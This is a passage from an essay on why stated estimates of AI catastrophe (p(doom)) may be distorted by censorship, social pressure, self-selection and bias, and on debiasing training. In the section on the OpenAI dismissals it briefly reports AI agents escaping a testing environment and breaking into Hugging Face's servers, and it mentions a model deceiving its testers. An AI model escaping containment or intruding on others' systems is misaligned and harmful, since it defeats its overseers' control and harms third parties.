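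A ban on discussing an idea hides reassuring arguments along with frightening ones. After Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk on LessWrong, RationalWiki, an outside website, became the main source on the incident and spread the assumption that LessWrong users had accepted the argument. One user remarked in *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong thread, that Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had censored discussion of it for years. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

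The ban had ended by October 2015, when *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* appeared on LessWrong. The post puts much of the blame for the mythology on the forum's moderators, because users had little chance to correct mistakes during the ban. The ban remains part of the idea's appeal, and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* still presents it as a banned thought experiment that readers might regret reading about. Bostrom warned in 2011 that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

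People hear mostly about the bans that fail. A commenter on the 2015 post said that an automatic filter on a Reddit technology forum had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. If most suppression goes unnoticed like this, Roko's basilisk is an unusual case, and famous examples are a poor guide to how often silence affects people's estimates.

More attention doesn't necessarily mean higher estimates. The publicity may have frightened some readers and persuaded others that people who worry about AI are cranks. Nobody seems to have surveyed readers before and after they learned of the ban, so we can't tell from this case whether learning of it raised or lowered their estimates.

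### Why so few people estimate s-risks

Public probability estimates are harder to find for vast suffering than for any other worst-case AI outcome. The large surveys and forecasting tournaments mostly cover extinction, disempowerment or mass death.

The LessWrong post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* gives one of the few explicit estimates, a 0.1–10% chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after superintelligence arrives. The author guesses that several powerful AIs have a 90% chance of emerging in competition with one another, and that s-risks are 1–10% as likely as that. Multiplying these figures gives 0.9–9%, so the author seems to have extended the range at the lower end. The author regards s-risks as a top priority and calls the post "quick-and-dirty", so the estimate is better evidence of how uncertain people are than of how likely s-risks are.

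One reader replied that psychological trauma related to pain made it hard to think about s-risks, and that they avoided the topic out of fear. They guessed that a few alignment researchers avoid it for similar reasons. People who specialise in s-risks say that regularly thinking about suffering on this scale is demotivating and can contribute to depression. If people who can't bear the subject give no estimate, the few public estimates will come mostly from those who consider it important, and may be too high. If they give a low number to avoid thinking about it, their estimates may be too low.

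Others stay silent because they think s-risks are too unlikely to be worth estimating. A common view is that a misaligned AI would be indifferent to people and would kill them, while vast suffering would require a strange accident, such as an error that reversed the AI's goals. People who take s-risks more seriously point to other routes, including a sadistic person controlling an obedient AI, or conflict between AIs. Such outcomes are also hard to picture, which may lower estimates further. But if s-risks are extremely unlikely, not estimating them is a reasonable choice of priorities, and we don't need a taboo to explain it.

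Publicity could be risky too. Some s-risks involve one AI threatening to cause suffering to win concessions from another, so a detailed account of which threats would work might help someone make them. This is a good reason to withhold the details, but publishing only the probability of such an outcome would help a blackmailer very little.

S-risks are also hard to estimate because people may disagree about what counts as one, as they do with disempowerment. Some researchers use the term only for suffering that would be large compared with all the future suffering they already expect. When someone on LessWrong asked how likely s-risks were compared with extinction, the main reply was that there was no consensus, and it included no number.

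### What a filter does to an estimate

Withholding arguments can mislead people in either direction. Suppose, for example, that a group starts with a 10% probability that a certain kind of AI would cause a catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. A researcher then publishes a reassuring argument of a kind that is twice as likely to turn up if the danger isn't real as if it is. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its strength, so the odds fall by half to 1 to 18, a probability of 5.3%.

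The researcher has also looked for an alarming argument. The chance of finding one is 80% if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't, so finding one should multiply the odds by 4, and failing to find one should divide them by 4. The researcher has found one, so the full evidence supports odds of 4 to 18, or 18%. But the group has a rule against publishing alarming arguments, so listeners' conclusions depend on how they interpret the researcher's silence.

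| What the listener assumes | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody found an alarming argument | 1 to 72 | 1.4% |
| The rule would produce silence either way | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
| Someone found an alarming argument of normal strength | 4 to 18 | 18% |
| Someone found an argument ten times as strong | 40 to 18 | 69% |

Listeners who ignore the rule arrive at 1.4%, less than a tenth of the probability that the evidence supports. Those who take the rule into account stay at 5.3%. This is too low here, but it is right on average. They should think there is a 23% chance that the researcher found an alarming argument, and

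0.23 × 18% + 0.77 × 1.4% ≈ 5.3%.

Listeners learn more when a ban is visible, because they know someone had something to hide. If moderators remove only sound arguments, listeners should raise their estimate to 18%. Those who assume the hidden argument must be terrible will raise it to 69% and be even further from the truth than before.

Moderators may also remove bad arguments that upset people. Suppose a bad but upsetting argument turns up 60% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. The chance that moderators remove something is then 92% if the danger is real and 68% if it isn't. News of a removal should raise the estimated probability that the danger is real only from 5.3% to 7%. Some outsiders took the LessWrong ban as proof that the site's users believed Roko's argument, overlooking the possibility that moderators had removed a bad argument because it upset people.

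Selective sharing can also hide reassurance, as Yudkowsky's policy on rebuttals did. If a group publishes its alarming arguments but not the replies, readers who don't account for the omission will overestimate the danger.

Groups can lose information even when nobody means to hide it. Garold Stasser and William Titus began studying this in the 1980s with what researchers now call hidden-profile experiments. Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. All the facts together favour one option, such as a particular job candidate, but each member's own facts favour another. Groups choose the better-supported option much more often when every member has all the facts, partly because groups with scattered facts spend most of the discussion on what everyone already knows.

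The same thing could happen with estimates of AI risk. Suppose four researchers start at 10% and all know the same two reassuring facts, each of which halves the odds. Each also knows one alarming fact, unknown to the others, that doubles the odds. Working alone, each arrives at 5.3%, although their combined facts support 31%. They may even become more confident when they discover they agree. An infohazard norm would make the problem worse if each researcher decided their own alarming fact was too dangerous to mention.

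If the researchers in the group share two alarming facts and each has a different reassuring one, each arrives at 18% when the combined facts support only 2.7%. Nobody seems to have run a hidden-profile experiment on AI risk. Such an experiment could use invented evidence about a fictional AI, so that the experimenters could calculate the correct probability in advance.

### A deleted section and three dismissals

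In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted a review of cognitive biases for a long research agenda on AI and human survival. He chose biases that had replicated well, including the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their chances of success, and optimism bias, in which people think themselves less at risk than their peers. A prospective coauthor asked him to remove the review because academic AI researchers would know too little cognitive science to follow it. Critch removed it, and the coauthor later left the project. Critch later published the review separately and said that he probably should have put it back.

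Most of the biases on Critch's list would lead developers to underestimate the dangers of their own systems, so cutting the review left readers with fewer reasons to think that estimates were too low. However, the coauthor's objection was about the readers' background, and authors often cut unfamiliar material for ordinary reasons. Critch also recalls that academics at the time were very reluctant to acknowledge existential risk from AI because they feared looking weird. This makes a taboo more plausible, but the evidence is Critch's own recollection of a single editorial decision.

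People who work for AI companies may have more to lose by speaking. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information.

In a public letter, the three fired OpenAI employees said they feared that communications about their dismissal had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development platform. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired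 them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI disputed their account and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail about what the three had done.

The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because colleagues who don't know exactly where the three went wrong may avoid conversations that the rules allow. If they hold back bad news, outsiders' estimates could end up too low or too high, as in the worked example. But a policy on sensitive information doesn't have to stop anyone from stating a p(doom), and there is no public evidence that employees' estimates changed after the dismissals. Comparing employees' anonymous estimates with their public ones, at OpenAI and at other companies, would test this more directly.

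### When withholding is worth the distortion

Withholding dangerous information is sometimes justified even if it makes estimates less accurate. Suppose that publishing a possible route to extinction would raise the probability of extinction by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The benefits of better estimates would have to outweigh those deaths, as they could if publication led governments to take precautions that reduced the probability by two in a million.

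Bostrom thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the dangers of ignorance are often greater. He adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power and so tend to see publication as a threat. An AI company that calls its findings too dangerous to publish may be right, but it may also be protecting itself from criticism.

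People who withhold an argument can still reduce the damage to others' estimates. Bostrom suggests that when the danger lies in partial information, the best remedy may be to provide more. In the example, the researcher could announce an estimate of 18% and add that it would be 5.3% without an argument that is unsafe to publish. Listeners would then know how much the hidden argument raised the estimate.

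Readers would have to trust the researcher's judgment, and the announcement might attract curiosity, as the LessWrong ban did. The researcher could show the argument in confidence to a few people who disagree about the risk, and each could publish how much it changed their estimate.

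## Social pressure, signalling and self-selection

People may adjust what they say about AI risk to suit their listeners without changing what they believe. A researcher might state a high p(doom) to show loyalty to worried colleagues, or keep it quiet around colleagues who laugh at the subject. Someone who adopts a respected colleague's estimate, however, usually believes it. When people join AI safety because they already think the risk is high, the field's average estimate rises without anyone changing their mind.

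| | Private belief | Stated estimate | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing loyalty | Stays the same | Moves towards the group's view | A different answer when anonymous |
| Avoiding ridicule | Stays the same | Moves towards the listeners' view, or disappears | A different answer when anonymous |
| Copying respected people | Moves towards theirs | Moves with the belief | A different answer before hearing theirs |
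| Joining a like-minded field | Stays the same | Stays the same | A similar answer before joining |

The boundaries can blur, because a person who repeats a number for years may come to believe it.

### The smoke-filled room

In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, people rarely raised the alarm when two actors beside them ignored the smoke. But two calm companions are some evidence that nothing is wrong, so a version without actors is more informative. When three unsuspecting students sat together, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups, according to *Bystander Apathy*, a LessWrong post. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. If the students in groups had behaved the same way, at least one would have reported it in 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

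The usual explanation is that each bystander mistakes the others' outward calm for real calm. This is an example of pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that most others hold a different view from their own. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises surveys in which Prentice and Miller found the same misjudgment among Princeton undergraduates. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed the average student was. They can't all have been right, since their own comfort levels make up the average.

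It isn't clear whether being with others changed what the students in the smoke believed or only what they did. In the original report, quoted in Katja Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), students who stayed said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people. According to *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, a review of research on fires, other people's passivity may either make a danger seem smaller or lead people to ignore their own assessment.

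The tendency to do less when others are present is fairly reliable. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O’Mahony, describes a 1981 review of 56 comparisons, in 48 of which people helped more often when alone. But the effect can disappear when the danger is obvious. The British Psychological Society reports an experiment in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with others. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis that also found no such effect in violent or dangerous emergencies.

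AI catastrophe is more like the smoke than the large man, because people disagree about whether there is any danger. If the danger became obvious, this kind of pressure should weaken. However, in all these experiments researchers measured whether people acted and did not ask them to estimate a probability.

### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to explain why people might do too little about AI. He argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no development in AI to make worry acceptable in the same way before it was too late.

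Grace, who has helped run surveys of AI researchers, tentatively accepts that people hide their fear to avoid looking foolish, which she calls the "fear shame" hypothesis. But she doubts that fire alarms overcome this shame. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm also rang. She thinks real alarms work mostly because they alert people who haven't noticed a fire, or because an authority has ordered everyone out.

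In Grace's experience, groups usually become alarmed gradually. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another gets up to look, and each reaction makes it easier for someone else to show concern. She cites the ozone hole and early genetic engineering as cases where concern grew without a single decisive alarm. On this view, embarrassment slows people's response to AI risk but doesn't prevent it.

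She also questions whether fear is the main thing people are hiding. Wearing a cape in public, or leaving a silent room because banknotes seem to be falling outside the window, is just as awkward as showing fear, and neither suggests cowardice. In an earlier experiment, people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure if they thought others could also hear it, even though nobody could see how they reacted.

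If people mainly dislike standing out, social pressure would lower stated p(doom) in a sceptical university department and raise it in an AI safety office, whereas shame about fear would lower it in both. Grace thinks pressure against showing fear is somewhat stronger overall. But she notes that once enough worried people find one another, they can form a side whose members win approval for being worried and don't mind mockery from outsiders. She also points out that when people react differently in groups than alone, the difference doesn't show which reaction is wrong; the smoke in the experiment was harmless, so the students who stayed were right.

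### p(doom) as a badge

Some people in AI safety think p(doom) has come to signal which side someone is on. One Effective Altruism Forum user complained that members of the community use a high number to show they belong and to start conversations, while opponents use the term to mock them as "doomers". People in such a group may find it socially difficult to revise their number.

A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose own p(doom) was about 10%, described feeling this pressure. According to a well-known argument, breaking the risk into steps and multiplying the probabilities gives too low an answer. The forecaster felt that friends expected them to accept this argument outright instead of giving it some weight. The forecaster was also suspicious of how often people become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, reasoning that people taken away from their normal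 lives are more receptive to false ideas as well as true ones.

If people become more worried about AI after moving to the Bay Area, that doesn't establish that social pressure is the cause. They also meet researchers there who know the arguments and the latest results, and people who are already becoming worried have the most reason to go.

One person on the forum replied that the wider world discourages people from taking AI takeover seriously, and that they had needed like-minded peers to think about it properly. Another suggested that sceptics soften their views among effective altruists, while believers soften theirs everywhere else. Someone who disagreed with many of the community's views said they felt no massive pressure, and that people had mostly ignored their arguments but seldom treated them unfairly. Another commenter pointed out that this person's probabilities were close to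 the community's median, so they may have had less to hide. The discussion would also leave out anyone who stayed silent because of the pressure.

Surveys are more informative when people report both what they think and what they expect others to think, as in Prentice and Miller's work. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports such a comparison among about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers. The effective altruists were less enthusiastic about long-term future causes than about global health and animal welfare, although they had predicted the opposite. These answers concern priorities, but the strongest believers in AI risk made a similar mistake about probabilities when they overestimated others' forecasts in the 2022 tournament.

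*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, also found more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer had expected. A researcher who thinks all their colleagues are alarmed may keep a low estimate quiet, which makes others more likely to overestimate how alarmed the field is. However, the gaps AE Studio found could arise because the people who answered differ from the wider community they were trying to predict.

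There is some evidence that people who disagree about p(doom) disagree about substance and aren't only signalling loyalty to a side. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, guests reached 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They differed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about present facts. But the study covered reasons people gave in public, and someone who chose a number out of loyalty could find reasons for it afterwards.

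### Ten estimates with the evidence of two

Few people can spend years studying AI risk, so it often makes sense to rely on those who have. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums said whose opinion they relied on most about when advanced AI would arrive. The most common answers were themselves and the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Reliance on a few people was probably greater than these answers suggest, because some of the less famous people named may have taken their views from the more famous ones.

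This becomes a problem when an observer counts every opinion separately. Suppose a safety method is equally likely to work or fail, and ten researchers say one after another which they expect. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two-thirds of the time, so one researcher's evidence doubles the odds of the answer it points to.

Ten researchers who give their opinions of a method in turn can start what economists call an information cascade. Suppose the first two say the method will fail. The third has evidence that it will work, but assumes the first two have evidence too, and two pieces outweigh one, so the third also says it will fail. The other seven reason the same way and agree, whatever their own evidence suggests.

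An observer who treats the ten opinions as independent will double the odds ten times, reaching 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. But only the first two opinions added any evidence, so the odds should be 4 to 1, or 80%. A group that agrees in this way will be wrong one time in five, and adding a thousand more researchers wouldn't change that. The same process can also make people complacent, because if the first two researchers had said the method would work, everyone else would have said so too.

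Nobody in this example lies or gives in to pressure. The third researcher honestly thinks failure is more likely, with a probability of 67%, and a colleague whose evidence also points to failure would say 89%. The one-word verdict hides the difference. People usually give p(doom) as a number, which preserves more of their evidence, but their estimates can still share errors. If n estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

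n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.44, ten people are worth about two, and even a thousand are worth only 2.3. Such correlations can arise without any copying, for example when everyone reads the same report.

Someone at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours explained how they reached a p(doom) near 5%. They found the arguments of more alarmed experts persuasive and settled on a middling probability, then lowered it because they worried about group pressure among those experts. They recognised that lowering estimates for this reason could encourage experts to exaggerate. Another person suspected that people often say 5% when they mean only that they can't rule something out. Many people may therefore give the same 5% without each having independently found evidence for it.

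*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people name whoever they are deferring to when they report a timeline or a p(doom). *Broad timelines* gives probabilities closer to its author's independent view "to avoid deference cascades", so readers who want the author's best overall guess have to adjust for the difference.

### Who joins the field

Self-selection can produce a large gap between groups even if everyone is sincere and nobody influences anyone else. If 100 of 1,000 AI researchers put p(doom) at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, their average is 4.8%. If 20 of the more worried researchers and 9 of the others then move into AI safety, the average among those 29 will be about 21%, and the average among the rest will fall to 4.3%.

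Self-selection could also affect superforecasters. Talented forecasters who become convinced that AI is dangerous may leave to work on safety, which would make the remaining forecasters less worried on average. So selection can produce a low average risk estimate in one group as easily as a high one in another.

Organisers also select people when they send out invitations. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders*, the survey of 59 people at the February 2026 summit, complained of an "echo chambre". The commenter said the organisers had chosen guests partly for their shared outlook, given them memos by prominent members of the community, and then presented the poll as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. The survey's 25% median may still accurately measure what those guests believed.

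Selection affects arguments as well as people. Someone who finds AI extinction absurd will probably read about it for an hour and move on, while someone who finds it plausible may spend years building the case. A newcomer could then find more and better arguments for the danger than against it, even if equal effort on both sides would have produced equally strong cases. Defenders of high estimates reply that people have been arguing about AI risk long enough to find the main objections, and that readers can judge the arguments for themselves.

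### Careers, salaries and shares

Critics of high estimates often point out that safety researchers' jobs and status depend on the risk being high. A researcher who decided that the danger was negligible might have to start a new career. People who build AI have the opposite incentive. An engineer whose savings are mostly in company shares could lose a lot of money if governments stopped AI development to prevent extinction. Since the OpenAI dismissals, employees may also fear losing their jobs if they sound alarmed.

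Defenders of safety researchers reply that nobody who wanted to be rich would choose a career in safety research. One says they took a six-figure pay cut in 2022 to work on AI risk. Many safety researchers could easily find other jobs, so job security is a weak motive, but the wish for colleagues' respect is harder to rule out. Some employees of AI companies also give high estimates of the risk in public, as one Anthropic researcher did.

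It is unclear whether AI companies benefit more from playing up the dangers of their products or from playing them down. Grba (2025) argues that speculation about AI's possibilities and dangers drives industry practices and fuels corporate rhetoric. Claims that a product could end the world imply that it is powerful, which might attract investors.

Incentive arguments are too easy to make. Anyone can reverse the argument about safety researchers to use it against developers, or apply it to people who study nuclear war. A fire inspector earns a living from the danger of fire, but that doesn't make buildings safe. Someone's incentives are a reason to check their arguments more carefully, but they can't replace that check.

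Actions that would leave people worse off if they were wrong give some idea of whether they mean what they say. One forecaster who expected advanced AI soon said their family had therefore not paid off a student loan, and they had bought a car on the longest credit they could get. This suggests a sincere belief, though not necessarily a correct one. Most people can't gain much by borrowing like this, because they have to keep enough money to repay the loan if the world doesn't end.

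Political values can also give people a motive for a high estimate. A campaigner for a pause in AI development suspected that some libertarians in AI safety need a p(doom) above 90% to justify regulation they would otherwise oppose. Someone else in the field said this didn't match their experience, as they had often heard people say that a 1%, 5% or 10% chance was reason enough to act. The campaigner said their own estimate had risen from 20–40% in 2023 to about 60%, partly because of events but mainly because they had felt scared and powerless every day.

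### Familiarity with the arguments

Many safety researchers think sceptics give low estimates because they don't know the arguments. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) looked for a link between knowledge and concern. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics and 9% from AI safety researchers.

Respondents rated how well they knew several safety concepts. Most (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to share certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but the correlation was a modest −0.23, equivalent to about 5% of the variation in the answers. The gap was larger when respondents were asked whether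 "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AIs. Only 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors) agreed, compared with 41% of everyone else.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the fellowship that funded Field's work. They knew the terms because of their jobs, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A few people whose answers differ this much from the rest could produce much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Recalculating it without them would be an easy check.

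One part of the survey could in principle distinguish learning from selection, because each person read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings, including a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a more sober piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but Field found no clear effect of any text. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect, and it can't show the effect of years of study.

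Longer contact doesn't solve the problem if people choose it. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) used interviews with 97 AI researchers to look for signs that a conversation about alignment would still influence a researcher months later. But researchers who agree to such a conversation may already be more open to the subject than colleagues who decline.

A fellowship with more good applicants than places could separate self-selection from social influence by choosing among them at random. It would ask every applicant for a p(doom) before the draw and again a year later. If applicants started well above other researchers, that gap would be due to selection. If estimates then rose more among those admitted than among those rejected, the fellowship would have changed their minds. To find out whether the arguments or the company of other fellows caused the change,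 the organisers could give some of the rejected applicants the same reading to do at home.

### Named and anonymous answers

The most direct test of whether people say what they think would randomly assign them to answer anonymously or under their own names. One experiment would tell half of a group of AI safety researchers that colleagues will see their names beside their estimates, and make the other half's answers untraceable. A second experiment would do the same with employees of AI companies. Named researchers should give higher estimates than anonymous ones if loyalty raises estimates in AI safety, and named employees should give lower estimates than anonymous ones if company employees hide their concern.

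If individual answers typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, the study would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect. The summit's 59 attendees would be far too few. Some people would also refuse to answer under their own names, and the researchers would need to count them, because those with the most unpopular estimates might be the ones who refuse.

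Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI risk. Surveys often promise anonymity to everyone, which reduces the pressure but leaves no named answers for comparison. Even if named and anonymous answers matched, people might have taken their estimates from one another and sincerely believe them. To test for that, researchers could show the group's median to a random half of the participants before they answered, and measure how much closer their estimates were to it than the other half's.

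## Training people to judge small probabilities better

Anonymity can free people to state the probability they believe, but it doesn't make that belief more accurate. Psychologists have tried to improve people's estimates through training. Their best trials come from geopolitics and business, where they could later check whose judgment was better.

### Forty-five minutes of probability training

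The Good Judgment Project, the research team that discovered the superforecasters, ran randomised experiments inside a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. In the first year, the team assigned 1,593 people to receive no training, a module on imagining scenarios or a module on probability. Each module took about 45 minutes.

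The probability module taught people to look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and start from its base rate. It also taught them to average estimates from different sources and watch for overconfidence. They then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. In the version they used, 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and always forecasting 50% on yes-or-no questions gives 0.5. The table shows the average scores of people who worked alone.

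| When they made the forecast | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Year 1, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Year 2, first week | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Year 2, last week | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The improvement was modest but lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months. It remained after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how late people made their forecasts and how often they updated them. In the first year, the scenario module also helped, but less than the probability module. Trained individuals outscored untrained ones by 6 to 12% in each of the project's four years.

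Untrained forecasters improved far more as time passed than they would have with training. In the first year, their score improved from 0.44 to 0.31 between the first and last weeks of a question, as news arrived and the deadline approached. People estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 don't yet have this advantage, because the deadline is decades away.

The forecasters were also least reliable at the extremes. When they were 100% sure of an outcome early in a question's life, they were right only about 70% of the time. A forecast of 100% gives every other outcome a probability of zero, so many of them were treating real possibilities as impossible. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of exactly zero, but it doesn't show whether a forecast of 0.1% is too low.

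One forecasting question was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started from a base rate of about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on this question (1.44) than untrained individuals (1.31), equivalent to constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The trained teams may still have reasoned better, because an event with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. A single unexpected event can't settle which forecast was right, and the same would be true of extinction.

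### Games, videos and warnings

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two ways of training people to avoid particular biases, a 30-minute video and a computer game that took about an hour. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions in which errors were likely. After each level, they got feedback on how biased their decisions had been, along with practice problems.

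The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the tendency to think oneself less biased than others, and the tendency to attribute people's behaviour to their character instead of their situation. The second covered anchoring, assuming others think as one does, and judging probability by resemblance to a typical case. In each experiment, about 240 people completed the training and about 190 took a follow-up test two or three months later.

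| Reduction in biased answers | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

These figures probably overstate the benefit, because there was no untrained group and people may improve just by taking a similar test again. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) describe a later study in which people who watched an unrelated video also became less biased, though less so than those who played the games. They also consider the anchoring test too unreliable to interpret, which leaves little evidence that this kind of training would reduce anchoring in p(doom) estimates.

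The second game and video were much better at reducing people's tendency to judge by resemblance, and the improvement was still large after three months. The game taught players to avoid the conjunction fallacy, which could help them judge detailed stories about AI disasters.

Knowing about biases didn't protect people from them. Immediately after the first experiment, viewers of the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising and telling apart the biases, while players scored 59, yet the players gave less biased answers. Korteling and colleagues conclude that teaching people abstract facts about biases is not enough. In one study they review, training that taught definitions of biases and ways to avoid them produced no detectable improvement four weeks later. Training that had people look for the same error in different situations did improve their answers to a group of statistical problems.

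This fits Yudkowsky's warning that people may learn about biases only to find them in their opponents.

### Does the training transfer?

A test that resembles the training may only show that people have learned to pass the test. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore looked for an effect in ordinary coursework. They offered the first game to business students in Paris, who later worked on a case about a racing team in class. Nobody told the students that the two were connected.

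The case mirrored the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each student had to decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. A graph of the failures alone showed no clear link with temperature. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail. Of the untrained students, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the trained ones. The effect was not significantly weaker among students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier.

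The students chose their own training dates, so keener or more careful ones may have trained first. The trained group did score slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing students who played within three days before or after the case, and the gap grew to 73% against 48%. Here, less bias meant more concern about a disaster, so we shouldn't expect debiasing to lower risk estimates in general. But most of the trained students still made the wrong choice.

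Korteling and colleagues found only 12 adequate studies that followed people for at least two weeks, and only the Paris experiment tested real transfer. They suspect the students may have learned a narrow trick for testing hypotheses. Some later evidence is encouraging. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* found that high school students were still less prone to seeing false causes six months after the training, on a task that differed from the original. Professional analysts who assess national risks such as pandemics and wars have also shown less confirmation bias after a single training session.

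Training people to avoid cognitive biases has a small effect on average. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and found an improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, which means the average trained student would do better than about 60% of untrained ones. Swaryandini told the University of Queensland (2025) that covering a range of biases helped most, because several often act together.

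### Arguing against one's own estimate

Considering the opposite is a method in which people ask why their first judgment might be wrong. Korteling and colleagues note that it has reduced several biases. In a classic demonstration published in 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students with strong views on capital punishment read one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't.

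Some students were told to be as objective as possible, but they still thought the study that supported their side was better. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite result, and this largely removed the bias. The instruction to be objective failed because the students already thought they were being fair, while the question gave them something specific to do.

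The same question applies to much of the evidence about AI. Someone alarmed by a report that a model deceived its testers could ask what they would have thought of the same test if the model had behaved well. If they would have dismissed it as too artificial, they shouldn't let it raise their p(doom) by much. A sceptic who welcomes a reassuring test can ask what they would have thought of it if the model had behaved badly.

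Listing the ways an outcome could happen is riskier when people use it to produce a number. Support theory implies that someone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 0.01% and then lists ways it could happen will probably raise that estimate, even if it was right. Someone who starts at 95% and lists ways humanity could survive will probably lower theirs. The exercise tends to pull extreme estimates towards the middle, which helps only if they were too extreme.

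### Working on the feeling

Fear can raise estimates of risk and anger can lower them, so it seems sensible to deal with the emotion before choosing a number, for example by identifying its source. In a telephone survey by Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, published in 1983, people reported being less satisfied with their lives on rainy days than on sunny ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then realised why they felt gloomy. But much larger surveys have since found little effect of weather on life satisfaction, so the original result is weak support for the method.

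Naming the source of a feeling makes most sense when the feeling has nothing to do with the question. A man who has just heard that his mother is ill might notice that the news is affecting him and postpone his forecast. But if he is afraid because he has been reading about AI takeover, naming the source gives him no clear reason to discount the fear, since it may be an accurate response to what he read.

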